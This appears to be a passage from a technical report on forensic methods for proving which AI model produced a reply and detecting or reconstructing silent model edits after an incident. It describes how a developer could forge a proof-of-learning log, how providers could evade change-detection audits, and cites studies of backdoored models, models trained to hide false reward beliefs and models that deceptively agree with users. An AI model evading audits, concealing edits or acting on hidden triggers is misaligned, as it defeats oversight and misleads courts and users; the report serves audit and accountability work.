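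The provider has to keep the weights, because it normally can't prove a disputed reply without them. If it has deleted them, the user can still show that the provider made a commitment it can no longer honour.

These designs mostly assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money by serving a cheaper model. The provider could also run the advertised model to create a valid commitment, but that would cost about as much as serving the advertised model honestly. The expense wouldn't deter a developer that wanted to hide a death. But to send a misleading commitment with the original reply, the developer would have had to run the second model before it knew there was anything to hide. A commitment that reached the user with that reply is therefore good evidence, while one that the developer produces after the incident is worth very little.

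### False training histories

Sometimes the dispute is about how a developer made a model. The developer might say that a training run after an incident was a routine update, or that the model was never trained on certain data. The weights can't settle this, because training on different data can produce the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* also shows how someone could use this to forge a training record.

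The forgery targets proof of learning, a kind of training log that Jia and colleagues proposed. The log contains checkpoints from throughout training, with the data and settings the developer used between them. A verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training that followed it, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint in the log. The verifier has to accept small differences because hardware varies in how it rounds numbers.

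Each training step uses a small batch of $b$ examples:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights before the step, $\eta$ sets the step's size, and $\nabla L(w_t,x_i)$ is the gradient for example $x_i$, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error on that example. A batch affects the new weights only through its average gradient, so two batches with nearly the same average lead to nearly the same model. To hide an example, a forger draws many random batches that don't contain it, finds the one with the closest average, and writes that batch into the log, leaving the model itself unchanged. If the remaining difference is small enough to look like rounding error, the verifier accepts the false history. The paper demonstrated this on standard models and datasets of the time.

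Forging a training history requires the intermediate checkpoints and the freedom to rewrite the log afterwards. A developer could give up that freedom by sending a hash of every batch and checkpoint to a public log as training proceeds. It could then forge the history only if it knew during training what it would later want to hide. Verifiers could also accept only smaller differences if the developer used software that always rounds the same way.

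Zero-knowledge proofs of training are a stricter alternative, but they are slow. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, and proving the operations it covers for a 512-token sample took 131 seconds on the largest model. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens of pretraining, but about 15 days to cover a corrective fine-tune on 10,000 examples of that length. Developers might therefore be able to prove what data went into a corrective fine-tune long before anyone can prove how the original model was trained.

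Such a proof wouldn't rule out a second training run the developer never mentioned. The investigator would also need to check that the proof starts from the checkpoint in use before the repair and ends at the one in use after it. This check again depends on hashes the developer recorded at the time.

### What each method proves

| Method | What it proves | Against whom | In use in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
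| Hash | The file is the same as when someone recorded the hash | Anyone who alters the file later | Yes, routinely |
| Signed manifest with a timestamp or public log entry | The signer had these files by a certain date | A signer who later denies or backdates them | Yes, for some published models |
| Signed receipt | The provider said at the time that this version gave this reply | A provider that changes its story, but not one that lied from the start | Not standard for chatbots |
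| Attestation | Trusted hardware ran this program, which can identify the weights and the reply | The operator, unless it can break the hardware | Yes, for server software at Apple. Statements linking a reply to its weights are at the prototype stage |
| Full mathematical proof | The committed whole-number model gives the tokens that the proof checks | A dishonest provider | Prototypes |
| Sampled proof | Most of the computation and tokens are correct | A provider that falsifies more than the threshold | Prototype |
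| Recomputation | The reply or fingerprint fits these weights, allowing for rounding | A provider that used a noticeably different model | Usable now by anyone with the weights |
| Proof-of-learning log | The recorded training steps are plausible | A careless forger, but not always a skilled one | Research |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The training computation it covers is correct for the committed data and weights | A developer that misreports that run, but not one that hides another | Research |

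## Testing from outside whether a served model has changed

An outsider with only API access can't hash a model's files, and commercial chatbots don't yet come with cryptographic proof of which model replied. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found none that lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one described in its safety report. The provider's labels help little. For example, the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

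An outsider can check whether a served model has changed by sending it the same prompts again and comparing the new answers with saved ones. Suppose a business has built a chatbot on another company's model and saved several hundred of its answers to a fixed set of prompts. A customer then comes to harm. The business sends the prompts again and gets somewhat different answers, but this proves nothing by itself, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The business can use a two-sample test to assess whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one distribution, meaning the same model running in the same way. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. If the result is below a threshold set in advance, usually 5%, the business concludes that the service has changed.

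### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the model answered "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time before the incident and 50% of the time after it. The number of answers needed from each period is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size, known as its power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the business needs about 390 answers from each period. It would need about 1,500 from each to detect a fall from 60% to 55%.

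The business can't go back and collect more old answers. If it had saved only 50, it would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 50%, however many new answers it collected.

Using several prompts reduces the number of answers needed from each. If the rate falls from 60% to 50% on all of 20 prompts, the business can pool the results, and about 20 answers per prompt are enough. If the rate rises on some prompts and falls on others, the changes cancel out in a simple average, so the business has to measure the size of each shift regardless of direction. That takes about 50 answers per prompt.

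Testing each prompt separately makes false alarms more likely. With 20 prompts and a 5% threshold for each, at least one will raise a false alarm about 64% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% per prompt here. Detecting a change at that stricter threshold takes more answers per prompt, so researchers usually combine all the prompts into one statistic and test that once.

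### Comparing whole answers

Most answers are longer than "yes" or "no". Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted the two-sample test to free text. They measure the similarity $k$ of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. They then calculate a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

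Here $y$ and $y'$ are two old answers, $z$ and $z'$ are two new ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. In the yes-or-no example, two old answers match 52% of the time, two new ones 50%, and an old and a new one 50%, so the MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.02. If the model had still answered "yes" 60% of the time, all three figures would be 52% and the MMD would be zero.

To check whether the MMD is larger than chance would produce, the tester can pool the old and new answers, split them at random many times, and recalculate the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the test is positive.

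Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia ten times each. A statistical test on the answers had a median power of 77.4%, at the 5% significance level, against quantised and watermarked versions of the models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. An investigator may therefore be able to detect a corrective fine-tune without knowing its subject.

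In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints (particular models served by particular companies) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. When they used three sets of prompts, they divided their 1% significance threshold by three.

The test can also be wrong. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tried it on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which ones had substituted models. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of the honest endpoints and missed 18.67% of the substitutions. They also audited 24 endpoints run by unofficial resellers, using a different method that identifies models by their style of answering, and 11 didn't match the model they advertised. Before accusing a developer of changing a model, a business that bought access through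 a reseller should therefore check whether the reseller ever supplied that model.

### Detecting smaller changes

Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. These can reveal a change in the model that is too small to alter its answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each token's log-probability over ten requests from each period, measure how much the averages differ between periods, and shuffle the results between periods to judge whether the difference is more than noise.

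Log-probability tracking and other methods were tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the test from Gao and colleagues, and could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had much more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and changes the model far less. LoRA also takes less compute, so a developer in a hurry might well choose it for a repair.

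Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a method that works nearly as well without log-probabilities. At temperature zero, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But on a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding determines which one the model outputs. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model outputs the same token every time. To find these prompts, they send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They save 50 answers to each of five prompts, and later collect three new answers to each. If the model hasn't changed, three answers to an evenly tied prompt will still agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand tests.

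The tester has to set this method up in advance, because they can only find the original model's ties while that model is still running.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requires a trusted copy of the original model instead of saved answers. The test sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts to the API once each and uses the copy to generate 100 answers to each prompt. For each prompt, it then ranks the API's answer among the copy's answers by how predictable its words are according to the copy's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top. The test reliably detected hidden system prompts that instructed a model to ignore its safety rules, but it mostly missed 8-bit quantisation. Outsiders can normally use it only on open-weight models, but after an incident a court's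 expert could use it to compare a sealed copy with the live service.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, question a model about obscure facts at the edge of its knowledge. The model keeps giving the same answer to such a question, sometimes a wrong one, and other models are less likely to give that answer. The test is designed to detect when one model has been swapped for another, while ignoring changes to prompts and settings.

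| What the tester compares | What the tester needs beforehand | New answers per test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Saved answers to the same prompts | 250 | 77.4% median power against quantisation and watermarks |
| Log-probabilities | Saved log-probabilities | 10, of one token each | AUC of 0.915 |
| Near-tied tokens | Tied prompts, with 50 saved answers to each | 15, of one token each | AUC of 0.90 |
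| Ranks of answers | A copy of the original model | 100 | Detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, but mostly missed 8-bit quantisation |
| Obscure facts | Saved answers to the same questions | 105 to 681 | Detected all 155 model swaps, with no false alarms in 16 checks |

These results come from different experiments, so they don't rank the methods precisely.

### What else sets off an alarm

A positive result shows that the service changed, but not that anyone edited the weights or why they would have. The provider may have quantised the model, moved it to new hardware, sent requests to another version, or changed a system prompt or filter.

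Zhu and colleagues found that one company's version of a Mistral model failed the MMD test every time because its software left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the space reduced the failure rate to 21%. When Fang and colleagues kept the same model and changed only the role prompt, the temperature or the documents supplied to it, the MMD test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. Their own test raised none. But a corrective fine-tune would probably leave most of the model's knowledge of obscure facts unchanged, so a test that ignores changes to the system prompt might also miss the fine-tune an investigator is looking for.

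Faults can look like deliberate changes too. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Requesting a dated or fixed version rules out only some of these explanations. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's answers drifted under an identifier that Anthropic describes as a fixed snapshot. One difference was in how often the model reasoned before answering. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and advises researchers to record the date of every test.

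*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June on the same date-stamped version of GPT-4o. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation". Something does seem to have changed, but the zeros might also have come from a different answer format that the researchers' software couldn't read.

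Often only the provider can confirm what caused a suspected change. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking on 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four companies about some of these, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. In the later study of near-tied prompts, 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, and a public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model.

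An outsider who tests a model every day can at least tell when it changed. If its answers shift between Tuesday and Wednesday, a lawyer or regulator can ask for the deployment records from those two days. That request is harder to refuse than one for all the deployment records.

### What defeats the test

Usually, nobody saved earlier answers for comparison. An investigator can look for conversations that other users kept, but those may have used different settings or hidden context, which could explain an apparent change in the model.

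Log-probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues could get them from only 23% of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token tests of those models impossible there.

A dishonest provider can also recognise the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could spot familiar benchmark questions and send only those to the original model. It could also send only some of its traffic to the substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantised model, the MMD test did no better than chance. Ordinary-looking prompts make the test harder to recognise. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a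 stronger defence, in which the provider and auditor agree on a large pool of questions and cryptography hides which ones the auditor is using. The provider has to cooperate, so this defence suits a regulator better than a private litigant.

Developers who want to hide an incident can send test questions to the original model only if they keep that model, which is the evidence they would want to destroy. They could store its old answers instead, but these would only cover questions they had foreseen.

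A negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed. The test may have used too few answers, or the repair may affect only conversations unlike the test prompts.

### Collecting reference samples in advance

Independent parties such as universities, regulators and consumer groups should collect answers routinely, before anyone knows which model will cause harm, because old answers can't be replaced. Fifty answers to each of 50 prompts, at 300 tokens per answer, come to 750,000 tokens. They would cost about $9 at $12 per million tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1.

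The prompts should include ordinary requests, sensitive subjects such as self-harm, and some long conversations. A one-letter prompt can show that a model changed, but not whether it became more or less harmful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. For agents, collectors should also record which tools the model chooses, since *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of two-sample test to those choices.

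Collectors should take at least two samples before any incident, on different days, to learn how much the service's answers normally vary. They should save the full request, settings, time and type of account with every answer, and get a trusted timestamp for a hash of the collection. They also need samples from the consumer app because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

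Continuous testing needs a statistical method designed for it. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that ordinary tests assume the number of answers was fixed in advance, so repeating them after every new answer produces more and more false alarms. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an ordinary test with a 5% threshold eventually raised a false alarm in 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An "anytime-valid" test, which keeps its error rate however often someone checks, did so in 3%.

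Contracts may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined restrict benchmarking, or ban competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. They propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance, possibly on condition that testers publish their methods and notify the provider. Notice should come after sampling, since a provider that knows about a test beforehand can prepare for it.

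## Comparing two versions to find what was edited

Outside tests can show that a service changed but reveal little about what changed. An examiner who has the weights can learn more from model diffing, which compares two versions of a model to find differences in their internals and behaviour. It works best with the versions from just before and just after a repair. If the earlier version is gone, the examiner may still be able to compare the later one with a related base model, the more general model that the developer fine-tuned. The later version alone provides the weakest evidence.

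### Subtracting one version from the other

A language model's weights are mostly in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. An examiner with both versions can subtract each old matrix from the new one:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$$

If the developer didn't change a matrix, every number in $\Delta W$ is zero. The subtraction therefore shows which layers changed, and that alone may contradict the developer's account of the repair. Both versions need to be at the same numerical precision, because converting a model to lower precision slightly changes nearly every weight.

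A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million numbers, too many for anyone to read. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference into simple parts, from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T},\qquad \Delta W\,a=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot a)\,u_i$$

The second formula gives the effect of the change when a layer receives input $a$. Each $v_i$ is a pattern in the input, $u_i$ is what the change adds to the output when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The leading directions are those with the largest $\sigma_i$. Fine-tuning strengthens the model's response to whatever the training examples have in common, so after a repair based on conversations about self-harm, some leading directions may be active mainly in such conversations.

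The number of parts is called the rank. LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, keeps the rank low. A rank-16 update to this matrix needs 16 pairs of vectors, with 4,096 numbers in each vector. That makes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, under 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. If the developer used such an adapter, those 16 pairs describe the whole change to the matrix, apart from rounding.

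Ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes across more directions. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) found that in a typical layer of three small models, the top 16 directions made up only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one important matrix. An examiner who reads only the leading directions could miss most of the change.

### Finding the subject of an edit

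In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used leading directions to detect when a conversation touches on something a model learned or lost in fine-tuning. They took the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and measured how closely its internal activity lined up with each direction, recording the highest and lowest values. If a later conversation fell outside the range for any direction, the method flagged it and widened that range.

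The first tests used models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Here, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of conversations containing the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with different trigger words went much better. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations in every set-up.

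The results for unlearned models varied more:

| What the developers had done | Conversations on the removed subject flagged | Ordinary conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a model to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Redirected internal representations of harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |
| Used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge | 36.2% | 0.7% |

After an incident, an examiner who doesn't know the subject of an edit can run many ordinary conversations and read the ones with the most extreme values. For the Harry Potter model, many of these were about Harry Potter, so an examiner could discover what a repair was about without seeing the repair data. This works only if some of the conversations touch on the subject, so they should include the incident transcript and others like it.

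### Checking the developer's account

A developer will usually say what a repair was for. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, describe a way to check such claims from the weights alone. They fine-tuned copies of the same starting model to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks. They averaged the weight changes from the first group to get $\mu_C$ and those from the other two to get $\mu_N$. They then found the mixture of the two averages that best matched an unknown change:

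$$\Delta W\approx\gamma_C\,\mu_C+\gamma_N\,\mu_N,\qquad s_H=\frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

A score $s_H$ near 1 means the change resembles training to comply, and a score near 0 means it doesn't. The hardest test used pairs of models trained on identical prompts, where one learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other learned to refuse them. The score separated them with an average AUC of 0.988 across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The decomposition from Zhong and Raghunathan, adapted to compare weights without running any conversations, had an AUC of only 0.566.

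The method needs reference models for the kind of change it is meant to detect. Its AUC on backdoors was 0.23, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.72 when Bao and colleagues added backdoored reference models. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, so it is unclear whether the method would work for repairs that use reinforcement learning.

Bulut's experiment shows why an examiner also needs the developer's instructions. A script produced a one-page list of the tokens that a weight change affected most. A language model then read the list with a short brief on what the update was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 small models with a backdoor that redirected web requests to another address, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the brief said that the redirect was intended, the language model flagged one of the same 47. Engineers might well redirect web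 requests for a good reason, such as moving to a new server, and an examiner can't tell from the weights whether they had one.

A simple script of fixed rules did nearly as well as the language model at reading the page. With LoRA adapters, the language model found none of 48 backdoors from the page. When Bulut instead gave it a comparison of the two versions' outputs on six example tasks, it found 41 of those 48, and 46 of the original 47. An examiner who can run both versions should do so.

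### Running both versions on the same text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 random web texts. They recorded the models' activations (internal representations) for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the two versions. They then translated this difference into the tokens it most resembled. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the web texts had nothing to do with finance. When they added the difference to the model's activations as it generated text, the output was much like the fine-tuning data.

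They tested this on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to both versions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Specific details were harder to recover, and the agent with the results got most of them right for only 30% of the models.

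Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. The examiner calculates how much the model's score for each possible next token $v$, called a logit and written $\ell^v$, changed after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

With the suggested settings, investigators compare the two versions' token scores at 30 points in each of 1,000 ordinary texts, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each point, and count which tokens come up most often. To look for what a repair removed, they can swap the two versions, which lists the tokens whose scores fell instead. Since the method needs only the scores, a developer could run both versions under supervision without handing over the weights.

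Kocher and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it on 52 false claims about which answers earn high scores in training, such as the claim that recipes containing chocolate do, and had then trained it to hide the effects. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate". One claim, about colour words in Spanish answers, showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text. An examiner should therefore choose some texts that resemble the incident.

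Differences between the two versions' scores can sometimes reveal the content of the training data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that gives both versions a vague opening and exaggerates the difference between their scores as the text continues. The paper reports that this recovered specific facts from the fine-tuning data where activation differences had given only the rough subject. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes a similar way to extract data that a developer removed, even if the developer did so by retraining the model from scratch. This could help an examiner, but if the removed data includes somebody's private details, a court should limit who gets access to both versions.

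A crosscoder is a more elaborate tool. It is a separate network that learns to describe both versions' activations with one list of features, ideally corresponding to recognisable ideas:

$$a_{\text{before}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{before}},\qquad a_{\text{after}}\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{\text{after}}$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is in a given text, and the two $d_i$ are its effects in the two versions. A feature with a large effect in only one version is a candidate for what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), designed for narrow fine-tuning, found a relevant feature in all ten test models, while earlier designs found one in at most six. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used crosscoders to compare models from different companies, whose weights can't be subtracted from each other. Each comparison required 100 million pairs of activations.

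An examiner may not need to analyse the models' internal features. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that using a language model to describe differences in two models' behaviour worked about as well as a method based on internal features. A court would probably also find such a description easier to follow, since the examiner can show the answers it is based on.

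Developers have also compared versions of their own large commercial models. OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o by comparing its internal features before and after training on bad data. Kocher and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a section on exaggerating score differences to bring out rare behaviours. There seems to be no published study in which outside investigators received two versions of a commercial model after an incident.

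### When only a related base model survives

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public Llama model for a support chatbot, the chatbot harms somebody, and the company retrains it and overwrites the original. The examiner can still subtract the public base model from the repaired one, but the result combines two changes:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}-W_{\text{base}}=(W_{\text{incident}}-W_{\text{base}})+(W_{\text{repaired}}-W_{\text{incident}})$$

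Without the incident version, subtraction alone can't separate the company's original fine-tuning from its repair. The repair may still stand out if it was narrow. Minder and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on false facts with base models that had no chat training, so the difference also included all the chat training. Their agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

The examiner also needs to know what normal fine-tuning does to the same base model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly a weight change acted on it. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what seemed to stand out came from the base model. Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was compared with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes. By this measure,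 the top token was part of the secret trigger in all 14 backdoored models, each of which had fewer than half a billion weights. If the company in the example still has its original training data, an examiner could fine-tune the public model on that data several times and look for changes in the repaired model that none of these runs produced.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared three public chat models with their base models, using a million conversations. They found directions related to emoji and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Testing the models confirmed the emoji finding, as Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. OLMo's training data are public, and about 0.1% of the examples they sampled concerned Midjourney. But 1.7% to 3.7% concerned politics, and they found no direction related to politics. An examiner who finds no sign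 of a subject therefore can't conclude that the developer didn't train the model on it.

### When only the later version survives

Unlearning can leave traces that someone can detect without the original. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a small classifier to distinguish original models from versions altered with RMU or NPO, which scramble a model's representations of a subject or make particular responses unlikely. The classifier saw either the models' written answers or their activations just before the final scores. The first results column in this table is for general exam questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, where guessing would be right half the time:

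| Model altered with RMU | Accuracy from written answers | Accuracy from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% | 99.5% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% | 99.9% |

NPO was easier to detect. Chen and colleagues could identify it from written answers at least 99% of the time, even for Zephyr-7B, the smallest model.

These figures overstate how well the classifier would work for an examiner who has only the later version, because it was trained on original and altered versions of the same model. When it was trained on other models, its accuracy on Llama's activations fell from 99.6% to between 75% and 82%. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on both unlearned and untouched models, an unlearned model is only four times as likely as an untouched one to produce a positive result. The study tested only two unlearning methods and did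 not test corrective fine-tuning.

The next step is to find out what the developer removed. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone may be able to infer the target of unlearning even when the model no longer reveals the knowledge. Chen and colleagues could identify individual items from the removed data more than 70% of the time, using measures such as the model's uncertainty about its next token. This method tests candidates, so an examiner would need some idea of what the developer might have removed.

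Examiners who have only one version of a model can learn the most from it when someone has edited a single fact. The ROME method edits a fact by adding a rank-one change to one matrix in the model, which might then answer "Glasgow" when asked where the Greek army has its headquarters. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the new answer from the edited matrix, without the original matrix or the question. They made 600 edits for training and trained one layer of the model to produce the new answer whenever they inserted an edited matrix. They then tested it on edits that weren't used in training.

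They also tried to undo edits by splitting the edited matrix itself into parts. An edit of this kind is unusually prominent, so much of it ends up in the largest parts. They removed the 15 largest parts and checked whether the model then produced the same next token as before the edit.

| Model | New answer recovered, ROME | New answer recovered, r-ROME (a later variant) | Original token restored, ROME |
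|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 97.6% | 96.5% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 88.5% | 62.6% |

The restored answer can be plausible but wrong. In one of Youssef and colleagues' examples, a model originally placed a highway in Georgia, an edit moved it to Venezuela, and the reversal put it in Mexico. An examiner without the original model couldn't tell that Mexico was a mistake, so a reversed model is poor evidence of exactly what the original would have written. The researchers also found that removing the largest parts of a matrix disturbed edited models more than unedited ones, which could help to show that someone had edited the matrix at all.

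Decomposing a whole model without a base for comparison is much less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried it, they detected backdoors perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes only the matrix that produces the final token scores, and finds groups of tokens that reflect the training data. But Google's Gemma had almost the same matrix before and after its chat training, so a later repair might not detectably change it either.

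### Why real repairs are harder to read

Most of these studies used small open models and a single narrow edit. A commercial update may combine a safety repair with better coding, new languages and a different writing style. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The traces of narrow training also faded when the training data included unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues got better results with mixed data, but still missed many of the 52 false claims in the Llama model. The examiner should ask for every checkpoint between the incident and the present, so they can examine one update at a time.

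Some methods may be less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites research in which the AUC of a detector that uses only a model's weights fell from 1.0 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. But Chen and colleagues found that traces of unlearning in written answers were clearest in their largest model. Examiners should test a method on known edits to a model of similar size before relying on it in court.

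Someone who knows how an examiner will look for an edit can also make it less visible, sometimes without weakening its effect. Failing to find an edit is therefore weaker evidence that none was made when the developer had a reason to hide something and knew which tests to expect.

Even a clear difference may not be the cause of the changed behaviour. Khilar took all the weights that had revealed a backdoor's trigger and restored them to their original values, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. An expert who blames a particular change should undo it in a copy of the model and rerun the incident conversation many times.

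The weights also don't show when an edit happened. If the difference between two versions mostly concerns self-harm, the developer probably trained the model on that subject between them, but this could have been before or after a death. Training logs and hashes recorded at the time can establish the order of events. Evidence of the developer's reasons has to come from messages and testimony.

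## Trying to bring a removed behaviour back

Comparing weights can show that someone edited a model, but not which behaviour the edit removed. If only the edited version survives, an examiner can try to make that behaviour return. The least invasive tests don't change the weights, so any behaviour they bring back was still in the edited model. The most powerful test is further training, but its results are harder to interpret because it may teach the behaviour instead of reviving it.

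Examiners should run every test on a copy of the model whose hash they have checked, and give an agent only dummy tools. They should also write down in advance which tests they will run, how much training they will use and what will count as the behaviour returning, because enough training can make almost any model misbehave.

### Replaying and rewording the incident

The examiner starts by rerunning the incident conversation many times with the original system prompt, memory and settings. The model may give harmless answers only because the developer trained it on that conversation.

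The next step is to change the wording, format or setting. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model may learn a fact and still fail to produce it when a request takes a particular form. Behaviour can also depend on form. The GPT-4o models in the conditional misalignment study misbehaved far more often when a system prompt resembled their insecure-code training.

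How much of a removed behaviour returns under reworded prompts depends on how it was removed. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that agreed with users' false beliefs when a system prompt told them to please the user. With reworded instructions and a new kind of pressure, the original models did this on 23% to 75% of questions. After NPO, which only makes the deceptive answers less likely, the range was 17% to 56%. After the models were instead trained towards their own honest answers, the range was 3% to 10%.

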